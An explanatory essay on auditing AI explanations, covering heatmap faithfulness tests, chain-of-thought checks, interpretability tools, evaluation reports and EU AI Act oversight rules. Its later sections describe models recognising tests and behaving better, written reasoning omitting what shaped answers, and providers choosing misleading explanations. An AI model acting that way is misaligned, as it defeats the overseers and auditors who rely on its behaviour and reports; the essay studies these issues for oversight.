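# Who is competent to audit an AI explanation, and how auditor skill limits oversight

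## What an auditor of an AI explanation is asked to judge

An AI explanation is an account of why an AI system produced an output, or of how the system works. It may be a highlighted image, a written chain of reasoning or a technical report on the system's internals. Such accounts exist because nobody can find the reasons for an output just by looking at the system. A program that sorts medical images, for example, is now usually a neural network, a very long calculation whose settings come from training on examples rather than from a programmer. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used a fairly small network with 6,963,081 settings to look for pneumonia on chest X-rays. An auditor is a person or body that checks a claim about an AI system and reports whether it is true. Regulators, courts and customers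 who cannot check the claim themselves rely on that report, so the auditor's competence matters.

Suppose a hospital has bought a program that reads chest X-rays. It reports pneumonia in one patient and marks the lower right lung on the X-ray with a red patch. The patch is a heatmap, or saliency map, which is a picture of how much each part of the image contributed to the output. The supplier presents the patch as the reason for the finding and quotes a high score from its own tests. The hospital's managers ask an outside auditor with no ties to the supplier whether they can trust the program. The auditor has to judge whether the patch matches what the network did, whether the supplier's tests measured what the supplier thinks they measured, and whether the evidence justifies trusting the program in this hospital.

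### Is the explanation faithful?

An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers often conflated the two. For example, if a heatmap of a chest X-ray highlights a cloudy lung, it looks right to a doctor whether or not the network used that lung.

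Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people cannot judge faithfulness by eye, because anyone who understood the network well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also did not accept better human performance as proof of faithfulness. They imagined a program that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights than without them, since the sensible-looking ones go with correct answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the program reached its answer. By the same logic, a trial in which doctors read X-rays better with the red patches would not show whether the patches are faithful.

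The auditor has to experiment on the network. One test is to cover the highlighted region and see whether the finding goes away. Another is to replace the network's trained settings with random ones. If the heatmap hardly changes, it cannot reflect what the network learned. *RoentMod* (2025) cites several studies in which heatmaps stayed nearly identical under this second test. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) ran the same test on two chest X-ray networks in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, and the heatmaps changed almost completely. So an auditor can't infer much about one method and network from a result for another.

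The covering test can also mislead. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), its result depends on how large the covered pieces are and what the tester puts in their place. The paper requires a heatmap to mark every region that substantially influences the output and no others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because every available test is a proxy and the proxies can disagree. Jacovi and Goldberg thought a perfectly faithful explanation would probably never be found, and wanted faithfulness judged by degree for particular tasks and inputs.

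Other kinds of explanation raise the same difficulty. A language model can state its reasons or write out a chain of thought, and either text may be fluent yet omit what shaped the answer. An explanation can also describe a model's internal activity. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses a tool that splits a network's internal activity on chest X-rays into separate features, and a scale for rating each feature from 0 (real evidence of a collapsed lung) to 10 (a giveaway such as a chest drain or text burned into the film).

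### Does the test measure the right thing?

The supplier's high score comes from an evaluation, which is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, together with the report of its results. Zech and colleagues showed how such a score can be correct and still mislead. They trained a network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center and Mount Sinai. On new X-rays from the same two systems, it reached an AUC of 0.931. The AUC is the chance that the network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On X-rays from a third system, in Indiana, its AUC was 0.815.

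Much of the first score could have come from knowing the hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of those from NIH, so in the pooled test, roughly nine in ten X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and eight in ten without it came from NIH. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH one scores 0.861. The team also trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of X-rays from each. One of its cues was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture.

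The team then built training sets of 20,000 patients, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changing only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. With an even split, the AUC was 0.739 on X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. With nearly all the cases at Mount Sinai, it rose to 0.899 on X-rays from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. An auditor who relied on the score from the training hospitals would have recommended the program that did worse in Indiana.

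### Does the evidence support the conclusion?

Even if the supplier's heatmap is reasonably faithful and its test is sound, the managers may still conclude too much. They may, for instance, trust a finding whenever the heatmap highlights a sensible place. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether that trust is justified. They trained two networks on NIH X-rays and evaluated them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi, with 303,768 decisions per network. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' reported findings were wrong. At best, the hottest point of the map fell inside the diseased area 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for radiologists marking the same X-rays.

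For each finding, Chapagai and colleagues calculated how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest, where 1 means no more than an even spread over the image would give. For one of the two networks, the typical value was 1.55 to 1.67 at every site, for both right and wrong findings. They reason that a confident false alarm arises because something in the chest resembles disease, and the heatmap highlights it. Adding this measure to an error detector built on the network's own confidence raised the detector's AUC by at most 0.011. They did not show the heatmaps to radiologists, so how human readers would use them remains unknown.

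In the same study, that network still ranked Stanford X-rays well for edema (fluid in the lungs), with an AUC of 0.83. But with the cut-off tuned at NIH, it caught fewer than 1% of the cases at Stanford, compared with 42% at NIH. The AUC measures how well the network ranks X-rays, so it doesn't justify a hospital using the network with its original cut-off.

A clean report is an audit report that lists no serious flaw. Its value as evidence depends on the auditor's detection rate, which is the share of real flaws of a given kind that the auditor finds, and false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound systems in which the auditor reports a flaw. Suppose 10 of 100 hospital programs have a serious flaw, and the auditor wrongly faults one sound program in ten. With a detection rate of 80%, the auditor clears 83 programs, 2 of them flawed, so a clean report lowers the chance of a flaw from 10%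 to about 2%. With a detection rate of 20%, the auditor clears 89 programs, 8 of them flawed, so a clean report lowers the chance only to about 9%. The hospital cannot tell the auditor's detection rate from the report. Measuring that rate requires flaws that somebody already knows about, such as planted flaws, which are defects put into a system on purpose to see whether auditors find them.

### Who does the judging

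Company reviewers work for the developer and decide whether a system is fit to release and what to fix first. Third-party auditors are independent of the developer and decide whether its claims are true. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and decide what to report about their dangers. The British one is the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American one is CAISSI, which was called CAISI until 2026. Neither institute is likely to see the X-ray program.

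A regulator decides whether a product may go on sale or must come off the market. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration already approves medical devices that contain AI. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes how, for some high-risk systems in the European Union, part of that work falls to notified bodies, independent organisations that member states appoint to check products against the law. A judge decides whether an explanation counts as evidence and how much it proves. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and suggest this may be the worst case.

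All of these people are susceptible to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should lead them to reject it. Clinical trials have found that showing people explanations does not reliably prevent this.

### Skill, and three other things an audit can lack

An audit of the X-ray program can fail because the auditor lacks skill, access, independence or resources, and these failures look much the same to an outsider.

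Access means what the auditor is allowed to use. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of access, each of which allows different checks on the X-ray program.

| Access | What the auditor may use | A check on the X-ray program |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Cover the red patch and see whether the finding disappears |
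| Grey-box | Some internal values | See how close each finding lay to the cut-off |
| White-box | The whole network, including the means to alter it | Randomise the settings and see whether the patch changes |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, documents, the company's own test results | Count the pneumonia cases that each hospital supplied |

Independence means freedom from the company under audit. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) warns that when the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces little follow-up, the audit may be no different in practice from one the company does itself.

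Resources are mostly time, money and computing power. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI and the testing organisation Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even the lightest audit of a leading AI system costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, with very high uncertainty.

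One early audit shows how hard it can be to say which of the four was missing. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested a model from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic later wrote that it could have helped METR find more of the concerning behaviour had it known more about METR's methods, because drawing out a model's full abilities is difficult and most of the expertise is inside AI companies. This could be read as METR lacking either skill or access to Anthropic's engineers. More help from the developer could address both, but Casper and colleagues point out that a developer with too much influence over an audit undermines the auditor's independence.

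Skill deserves separate treatment because it is the hardest of the four to see. A contract can state what the auditor may inspect, who pays and how many weeks the work will take, but not whether the auditor would recognise a fault. More access does not make up for a lack of skill, since the hospital's outsider could receive all seven million of the network's settings and have no idea what to do with them.

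### Three experts and one X-ray

A radiologist, a statistician and an interpretability researcher (someone who studies how neural networks work internally) could each be excellent at their job and still miss different faults in the X-ray program.

A radiologist knows what pneumonia looks like and notices when an X-ray is odd, which is valuable. At Mount Sinai, scanners in the emergency department produced X-rays with black and white reversed and with distinctive lettering, which gave the network a clue to where each patient came from. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves. But some clues are invisible to any doctor. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained networks that identified patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays with AUCs of 0.95 or more, which clinical experts cannot do. If a program used that ability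 to misdiagnose every Black patient, radiologists who had only the same images could not tell.

A statistician with the patients' records could tell by working out the error rate for each group. The statistician would also ask how many cases each hospital contributed, and so find the fault behind the 0.931. But a program that has learned to detect collapsed lungs by spotting chest drains may well pass a test on outside data, which is the statistician's best tool, because doctors at many hospitals treat collapsed lungs with drains. The program then misses patients who have just arrived in the emergency department and have no drain yet, a problem an auditor can see only by knowing what the drain is for.

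An interpretability researcher might find a feature inside the network that responds to tubes, but would need medical knowledge to judge that the drain is a giveaway and not a sign of disease. The researcher's own tests can also give false reassurance. The heatmaps that Chapagai and colleagues studied passed the randomisation test, which meant they depended on what the networks had learned, but they were still almost useless for telling right findings from wrong ones. Showing this required comparing thousands of findings with radiologists' verdicts.

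Being very good at one of these jobs may not help much with noticing what lies outside it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 experienced radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists did not report it, though eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) pooled 14 studies of this effect and found that 62% of novices and 56% of experts had missed the unexpected object, a difference that could be due to chance. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (Robson and Tangen, 2023) found that professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large unexpected object, probably because part of expertise is filtering out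 what seems irrelevant.

None of these experiments involved an audit of an AI system. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, also caution that many of the medical studies are too weakly designed to show why people missed what they did. If inattention is the cause, they doubt that more training would fix it, and they suggest a further review by people with a different task, who might be looking for the object that was overlooked.

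## Listing the skills each kind of explanation demands

An audit needs different experts for different kinds of evidence. For an AI system, the evidence is usually one of four things: numbers or colours showing how much each part of an input mattered, a language model's written reasoning, a report on a model's internal activity, or an evaluation report. Each can mislead in a different way, and someone who can find the faults in one may not know how to check another.

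### Feature attributions and heatmaps

A feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. Heatmaps are feature attributions for images.

The numbers depend on the method. Imagine a very simple X-ray program that uses only two facts: how cloudy the lungs are, on a scale from 0 to 10, and whether the picture shows one hospital's metal token (1 if it does, 0 if it doesn't). The program calculates

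score = 0.5 × cloudiness + 3 × token

and reports pneumonia if the score is high enough. An X-ray with a cloudiness of 4 and a token scores 2 + 3 = 5.

The gradient method gives the change in the score when each input rises by one, which is 0.5 for cloudiness and 3 for the token. Multiplying those numbers by the inputs, 4 and 1, gives 2 and 3. Other methods, such as the widely used SHAP, compare the X-ray with a set of reference X-rays. If the reference X-rays come from all hospitals, have an average cloudiness of 2 and show a token half the time, cloudiness gets 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 1 and the token gets 3 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.5. If they all come from the hospital that uses tokens, with the same average cloudiness, the token gets 3 × (1 − 1) = 0. This last explanation gives the token no credit, although the token supplied three of the five points and the arithmetic is correct. An auditor therefore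 needs to know which method and reference X-rays the supplier used.

The example also shows how the randomisation test works. Replacing 0.5 and 3 with random numbers, say −1.2 and 0.7, changes the gradient explanation to −1.2 and 0.7, as it should. A method that just coloured in the cloudy part of the lung would give the same picture as before. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied this idea to image networks. They scrambled the trained settings layer by layer, starting nearest the output, and compared the heatmaps before and after. They also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise which label goes with which picture, so it does no better than guessing on new pictures. If its heatmaps look like those of a properly trained network, the properly trained network's heatmaps can't show what it learned about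 the link between pictures and labels.

Plain gradients passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, another common method. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, and their heatmaps hardly changed when the team scrambled the settings. These heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using a network. People probably found them convincing because a neat outline of a bird looks like a good reason to answer "bird".

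Two other methods gave mixed results. One of them multiplies the gradient by the input, as in the example. After the team had scrambled several layers, the bird was still visible, although the numbers had changed and parts that had counted for the answer could now count against it. The two-fact program shows how this happens. For an X-ray without a token, this method gives the token 0 × 3 = 0, and the result would be 0 whatever number replaced the 3. So the shape of the input shows in the picture regardless of what the network has learned. An auditor who runs the test should compare the numbers, including their signs, because the pictures can look alike even when the numbers differ.

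*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and this time Guided Backpropagation passed. The auditor therefore has to run the test on the system under audit. A machine learning engineer can do this if the supplier allows access to the network's settings.

A heatmap that passes the test may still fail to reveal a fault nobody suspects. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on an irrelevant cue, such as a hospital tag on X-rays of hands, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to a new image produced the answer linked to that cue more than 85% of the time. When the researchers knew about the tag and chose X-rays that contained it,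 the heatmaps highlighted it, but they also tended to highlight it when the network ignored it. On X-rays without the tag, which an unsuspecting auditor might well be looking at, the heatmaps gave no clear sign of the fault. The heatmaps did poorly at revealing reliance on the blurred background even when the researchers knew it was there.

The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a program that identifies dog breeds. Among people who had not been warned about irrelevant cues, the median rating of a faulty program was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the program, and one of the three also lowered the rating of a sound program to 3. The only group that rejected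 the faulty program, with a median of 2, had been warned and used a concept test, which measures how much the output depends on an idea that somebody names in advance, such as stripes. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, uses a different way of scoring and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues.

Professional data scientists misread these tools as well. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 of them a program that predicts from American census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, along with a tutorial and a tool that charts the influence of each feature. The researchers had set up six problems. In one, they changed the recorded age of one in ten high earners to 38, which made predicted income spike at that age. On average, the participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, although the researchers counted any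 mention of confusion or suspicion. They still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the spike at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine learning experience, about half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. They had less confidence in the program than people who saw the correct charts, but they were no more likely to voice suspicion, and they rated the program just as ready for use. Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed. More experienced data scientists were less easily misled, so experience probably helps, but a job title in data science is weak evidence that someone can read these charts.

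### Written chains of reasoning

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning influences the answer because what a model has already written affects what it writes next, but a reader can easily be wrong about which parts mattered.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence in a reasoning text influenced a later one. They took 30 texts that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had written for school maths problems. They deleted one sentence, left the others in place and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the new version meant something different, the deleted sentence had influenced it. Eighty people with university degrees tried to pick the influential sentence from four candidates. They were right 29% of the time, compared with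 25% for guessing, and the best of them scored 48%. The most popular answer to each question was right about 40% of the time. People with a background in science or engineering did no better than others, and neither did people who used AI often or who spent longer on a question.

In one of the problems, a man called James runs sprints of 60 metres. Early in its reasoning the model restates the problem, including the length of a sprint, and a few sentences later it writes that each sprint is 60 metres. The later sentence stayed the same when the researchers deleted the restatement, although a reader would naturally assume that one depended on the other. Presumably the model could still take the length from the problem itself. But when the researchers deleted "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," the model instead began to plan what to work out first.

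The readers in the experiment weren't specialists in language models. They also scored much better on DeepSeek-R1's texts (37.8%) than on Qwen-3's (20.9%), so the result may not carry over to other models. Deleting one sentence at a time also misses some kinds of influence. If two sentences contain the same fact, the model can still use one when the other is deleted, so both appear irrelevant. An auditor who uses this check should also delete groups of sentences.

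This check is laborious. Levy and colleagues always left at least one sentence between the deleted sentence and the one they tested, because a model that loses its last sentence writes it again. A text of 100 sentences has 4,851 such pairs. The auditor also needs a model that will continue from edited reasoning. The researchers could do this with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, which anyone can download, but not with Claude or ChatGPT, for which the developer would have to provide access. Judging by the scores, careful reading by a clever person cannot replace this check. The work suits an engineer who knows language models and can design an experiment.

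Reasoning can also leave out things that shaped the answer. To catch these omissions, the auditor has to compare the reasoning with what the model did, for instance by reading the code it wrote or the log of files it changed. That takes a programmer, or someone else who knows the work the model was doing. A model could also learn to leave things out if training rewarded or penalised its reasoning. An outsider can't tell from the text whether training ever did this, so the auditor should ask the developer.

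Written reasoning may become less useful as models improve. Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that the need for tools to examine a model's internals is becoming more urgent.

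### Reports on a model's internals

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, which changes as it passes through the model's layers. Researchers can make these numbers readable in several ways. They can split them into separate features, as with the X-ray features for chest drains and burned-in text, or run a concept test. They can use a lens, which lists the concepts that the numbers at a given layer seem to represent. Anthropic has also trained its Claude models to turn internal activity into ordinary sentences, a technique it calls natural language autoencoders.

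A concept test only finds what somebody thought to look for. In the 2022 experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, it detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically. When they tested only the ordinary medical concepts, the faulty network looked the same as the sound one. The test missed the background blur even when they looked for it.

A lens can list spurious words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of Anthropic's earlier lens. The original averaged over many positions in a text, some so noisy that they spoiled the result. The new version mostly discards the groups of positions that give poor readings, then filters out words that appear spurious. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it picks up the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, though they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.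 Someone has decided which words count as spurious, and an auditor who sees only the filtered list can't tell whether anything important was removed.

Full sentences are easier to read than a list of words, but they may also be more persuasive than they should be. A trained model generates these descriptions, and like heatmaps, they can be plausible without being faithful.

Lindsey's update is fairly modest about what these tools can support. The team originally aimed to explain a network completely, which has proved difficult. Translating internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitors for deployed models. It also uses them to investigate misbehaviour, where much can depend on what was happening inside the model when it acted. However, the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability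 team had changed direction in a similar way a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes its move away from reconstructing how whole networks work and towards problems where it could measure progress.

An auditor can treat a worrying reading as a reason to investigate, but a reading with nothing worrying in it is much weaker evidence, since the tool may have missed a problem or filtered it out.

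The main check is to intervene. If a report names a pattern of activity as the cause of a behaviour, the auditor can suppress or strengthen that pattern and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. It also helps to run the tool on a model with a known flaw to see whether it finds the flaw. Both checks require white-box access and an interpretability researcher, preferably one who didn't build the tool. The researcher will often also need a domain expert, as with the chest drains on the X-rays.

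### Evaluation reports

An auditor checking an evaluation report has to ask what the test measured, how hard the testers tried, how many trials they ran and whether the model recognised that it was being tested. These questions are necessary even though test results may look simpler to check than an account of a model's workings.

A test can measure the wrong thing, as when the pneumonia network scored well partly by recognising hospitals. A language model might pass a written exam about laboratory work and still be unable to help someone whose experiment has gone wrong. The auditor can't tell from statistics alone whether the exam is a good stand-in for the work, and needs help from somebody who has done it. The auditor can then compare the exam with a more realistic task.

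Testers can also fail to bring out an ability that the model has. They might give it poor instructions, withhold tools that a real user would have, or stop too soon. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts will fail most tests that allow a single attempt, but a user who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰, if the attempts are independent). When a test is meant to rule out a danger, weak testing makes the model look safer than it is. The remedy is to have skilled people try again with better instructions, more tools and more attempts.

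Small samples cause a similar problem. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that 100 independent tests all go well is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. This is about 5% when *p* is 3%, so 100 clean tests can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 3% with the usual 95% confidence. At a million uses a day, that rate would mean nearly 30,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to 0.3% takes about 1,000 clean tests. The tests must also differ in more than wording, since a model that handles one question safely will probably handle ten rewordings of it safely too. A statistician can check all this if the report includes the number of tests and how the testers chose them.

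Finally, a model that recognises a test may behave better than in ordinary use. Tests often contain clues, such as invented company names or an oddly convenient opportunity to misbehave. The auditor can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but finding none proves little, because the reasoning can leave things out. A better check is to remove the clues, or use material from real work, and see whether the behaviour changes. This takes an experienced tester and someone who knows what real work looks like.

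Many reports don't give readers enough information to answer these questions. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems, some from developers and some from outside testers. They scored each report on several points from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.25 for what the testers evaluated, 1.15 for how they did it, 0.35 for the access and resources they had, and 0.15 for who chose the auditors and who paid them. Twelve reports described the auditors' expertise, and three described their background. The scores measure only how complete the reporting was, so some of the testing may have been excellent. But a reader who doesn't know whether the testers had two days or two months can't judge how much a negative result means.

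### When the developer and the auditor want different things

The faults described so far can all result from honest mistakes. A provider can also deliberately make explanations misleading, and researchers have shown that this is feasible in realistic conditions. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that there is a problem even without outright tampering.

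Bordt and colleagues study post-hoc explanations of single decisions, which a separate method, such as SHAP, produces after the decision. They distinguish cooperative settings, where the people giving and receiving an explanation want the same thing, from adversarial settings, where their interests conflict. An engineer debugging her own program wants the most informative explanation she can get. A bank that has refused someone a loan would rather give an explanation that the customer can't use against it.

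A customer can use an explanation to contest a decision, or to do better next time, only if the explanation is true. But Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated program generally has no single true reason for a decision. Many reasonable methods can produce an explanation, most of them have adjustable settings, and they give different results. If the bank chooses the method, it can pick one that gives explanations in its favor, and an examiner has no correct explanation to prove the bank wrong.

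Their experiments on standard data support this. Four methods explained one program's prediction about one person, using 12 facts about that person. One method gave the first fact a large role, while another gave the largest role to the ninth. Some explanations instead name a change that would have led to a different decision, such as an income 10,000 euros higher. On a well-known set of German credit data, more than 100 explanations of this kind existed for each person. Two programs that agreed on 94% of their predictions could also have quite different explanations for a prediction they agreed on.

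Bordt and colleagues also think checking the explanations is a poor use of an examiner's time. To find out whether an explanation has anything to do with the program, the examiner needs to send the program inputs and see its decisions. But with that access, she can test the program directly, for example by comparing how it treats men and women, and no longer needs the bank's explanation. Where society is unwilling to leave the bank this much discretion, Bordt and colleagues see no solution except to forbid such programs and require ones simple enough to interpret directly.

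*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to limit what the bank can do. The bank commits itself in advance to one program and one method of producing explanations, without revealing the program's settings. It then attaches to each explanation a mathematical proof that it applied that method to that program. In tests on small networks and other simple programs, a proof took at most a minute and a half to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. This stops the bank from switching programs or adjusting the method for awkward customers. It doesn't answer the main objection, because the bank can still commit itself to a method whose explanations it likes, and the proof doesn't show the customer whether that method brings out what mattered.

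A regulator could remove more of the bank's discretion if the regulator chose the explanation method. Verma and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act does not specify techniques for explaining systems in audits. Even if it did, the bank would still decide how to build the program, which also affects the explanations.

*XAudit* (2022) is relevant to the claim that an examiner with access can ignore explanations, because it found that explanations can considerably reduce the number of questions an auditor has to put to a program on average, though not in the worst case. It leaves approximate or incorrect explanations to future research, so an examiner who distrusts the bank may not get this reduction.

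An examiner without direct access might instead compare the decisions and explanations that many customers received. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, studied how many customers this would take. An explanation such as "your income was too low" is supposed to hold for people similar to the customer, so checking it requires several other people from the same group. Suppose the group consists of everyone in the same half of the range as the customer on each of 20 facts. If the facts are independent, the group contains one person in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that for systems that use many facts, customers can't verify their explanations by pooling them, even in an organised campaign. They recommend a third-party auditor with more access to the program, which supports Bordt and colleagues' advice to test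 the program itself.

Philosophers have defended post-hoc explanations more broadly. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that they aid scientific discovery, and distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the phenomenon it predicts. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) responds to many objections, including that an explanation is not a justification. Neither paper does much to answer Bordt and colleagues, who already accept that explanations are useful in science and, to a degree, in medicine, where people largely share the same aims.

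The hospital with the X-ray program is somewhere in between. Its doctors and the supplier both want correct diagnoses, and heatmaps may help them find errors while they are improving the program together. When the supplier is trying to sell the program, it has a reason to show its best heatmaps. The hospital then has a reason to look for the worst, so its auditor would do better to choose the X-rays, the method and the tests. That makes someone who can design a good test of the program more useful to the hospital than someone who can interpret the supplier's heatmaps.

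### Matching the evidence to the people

The checks above require different people, and few individuals could do all of them.

| Evidence | How it can mislead | Main checks | Who can carry them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution or heatmap | It looks sensible but hardly depends on what the network learned, or it misses a cue nobody suspects | Randomise the settings; remove a suspected cue and rerun | Machine learning engineer, with a domain expert to suggest cues |
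| Written reasoning | It omits what shaped the answer, and readers misjudge which steps mattered | Delete sentences and rerun; compare the text with what the model did | Language-model engineer, with someone who knows the task |
| Report on internals | The tool gives spurious readings or finds only what somebody looked for | Alter the activity and watch the behaviour; try the tool on a known flaw | Interpretability researcher, with a domain expert |
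| Evaluation report | The test measures the wrong ability, is too weak or too small, or is recognisable as a test | Repeat it with realistic tasks, more effort and more trials | Experienced tester, statistician and domain expert |

Domain experts appear in nearly every row because engineers can often find out that a program relies on something without knowing whether it should. In an X-ray of a hand, the shape of the bones is medically related to the patient's age, but a hospital tag is not. Nothing in the network indicates this difference, and Adebayo and colleagues say that deciding which cues are spurious ultimately takes domain expertise.

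The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' studies show how people can miss problems when they lack domain knowledge. They had to notice that the data listed federal employment under three different names, "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." Only one of the 11 did. Someone who had worked in government personnel would probably have wondered how the three differed. In the survey, one participant approved of the program treating widowed people as more likely to have high incomes, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit. An economist might have objected that inheriting money is different from earning it.

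People affected by a program's decisions know things that are missing from its data. Bordt and colleagues give the example of a medical program whose data include age and blood pressure but not smoking. An explanation can only use what is in the data, so it may attribute a disease to the patient's age when the real cause is smoking. The patient knows about the smoking, but the engineer cannot discover it from the program. Similarly, a loan applicant can see that the bank has an old salary on file, or that an explanation recommending another 10,000 euros of income is useless to someone on a fixed pension.

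An applicant can't tell from a single refusal whether the bank refuses women more often than men. Finding that out takes records of many decisions and someone who knows how to compare them. An auditor of the bank's program should therefore interview some of the people it has turned down and use their accounts to decide which comparisons to run.

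## Reading an auditor's credentials

A hospital hiring an auditor for its X-ray program will usually see applicants' credentials before it sees their work. One applicant might have a professional certificate, and another might work for a firm that a government has approved to check products. Such credentials can be decent evidence that an auditor is independent or knows how to run an audit, but they are much weaker evidence that the auditor would have found the fault in the pneumonia network.

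### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules for high-risk systems, which include programs that decide who gets a loan and the AI in many medical devices. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Here the provider is the X-ray program's supplier and the deployer is the hospital.

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, overrule it, stop it and "remain aware of" automation bias. *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority". Authority matters because a radiologist who spots a wrong finding must also be allowed to ignore it.

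Neither article defines the necessary competence or sets out how to check it. When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The AI Act's duty to make people aware of automation bias may not achieve much. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the duty is hard to enforce and that the Act's focus on providers neglects two causes of the bias, the system's design and the context of its use. A radiologist with 200 X-rays to read in a morning might know about automation bias and still accept the program's findings without checking them.

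Hospitals and suppliers don't have to comply with these two articles yet. The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as loan programs, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The Omnibus also weakened Article 4, on AI literacy. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must "take measures to support the development" of that knowledge, and they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. A hospital could probably comply by running a sensible course from which some staff learned very little, but it will still need competent overseers once Article 26 applies.

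Overseers watch a system in daily use. Checking certain products before they go on sale is the job of notified bodies. Their work includes examining the supplier's documents and risk management, and testing the system. The rules for them have applied since 2 August 2025, according to *Article 31* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and they are more specific than the rules for overseers. (Article 70 deals separately with the staff of public authorities.)

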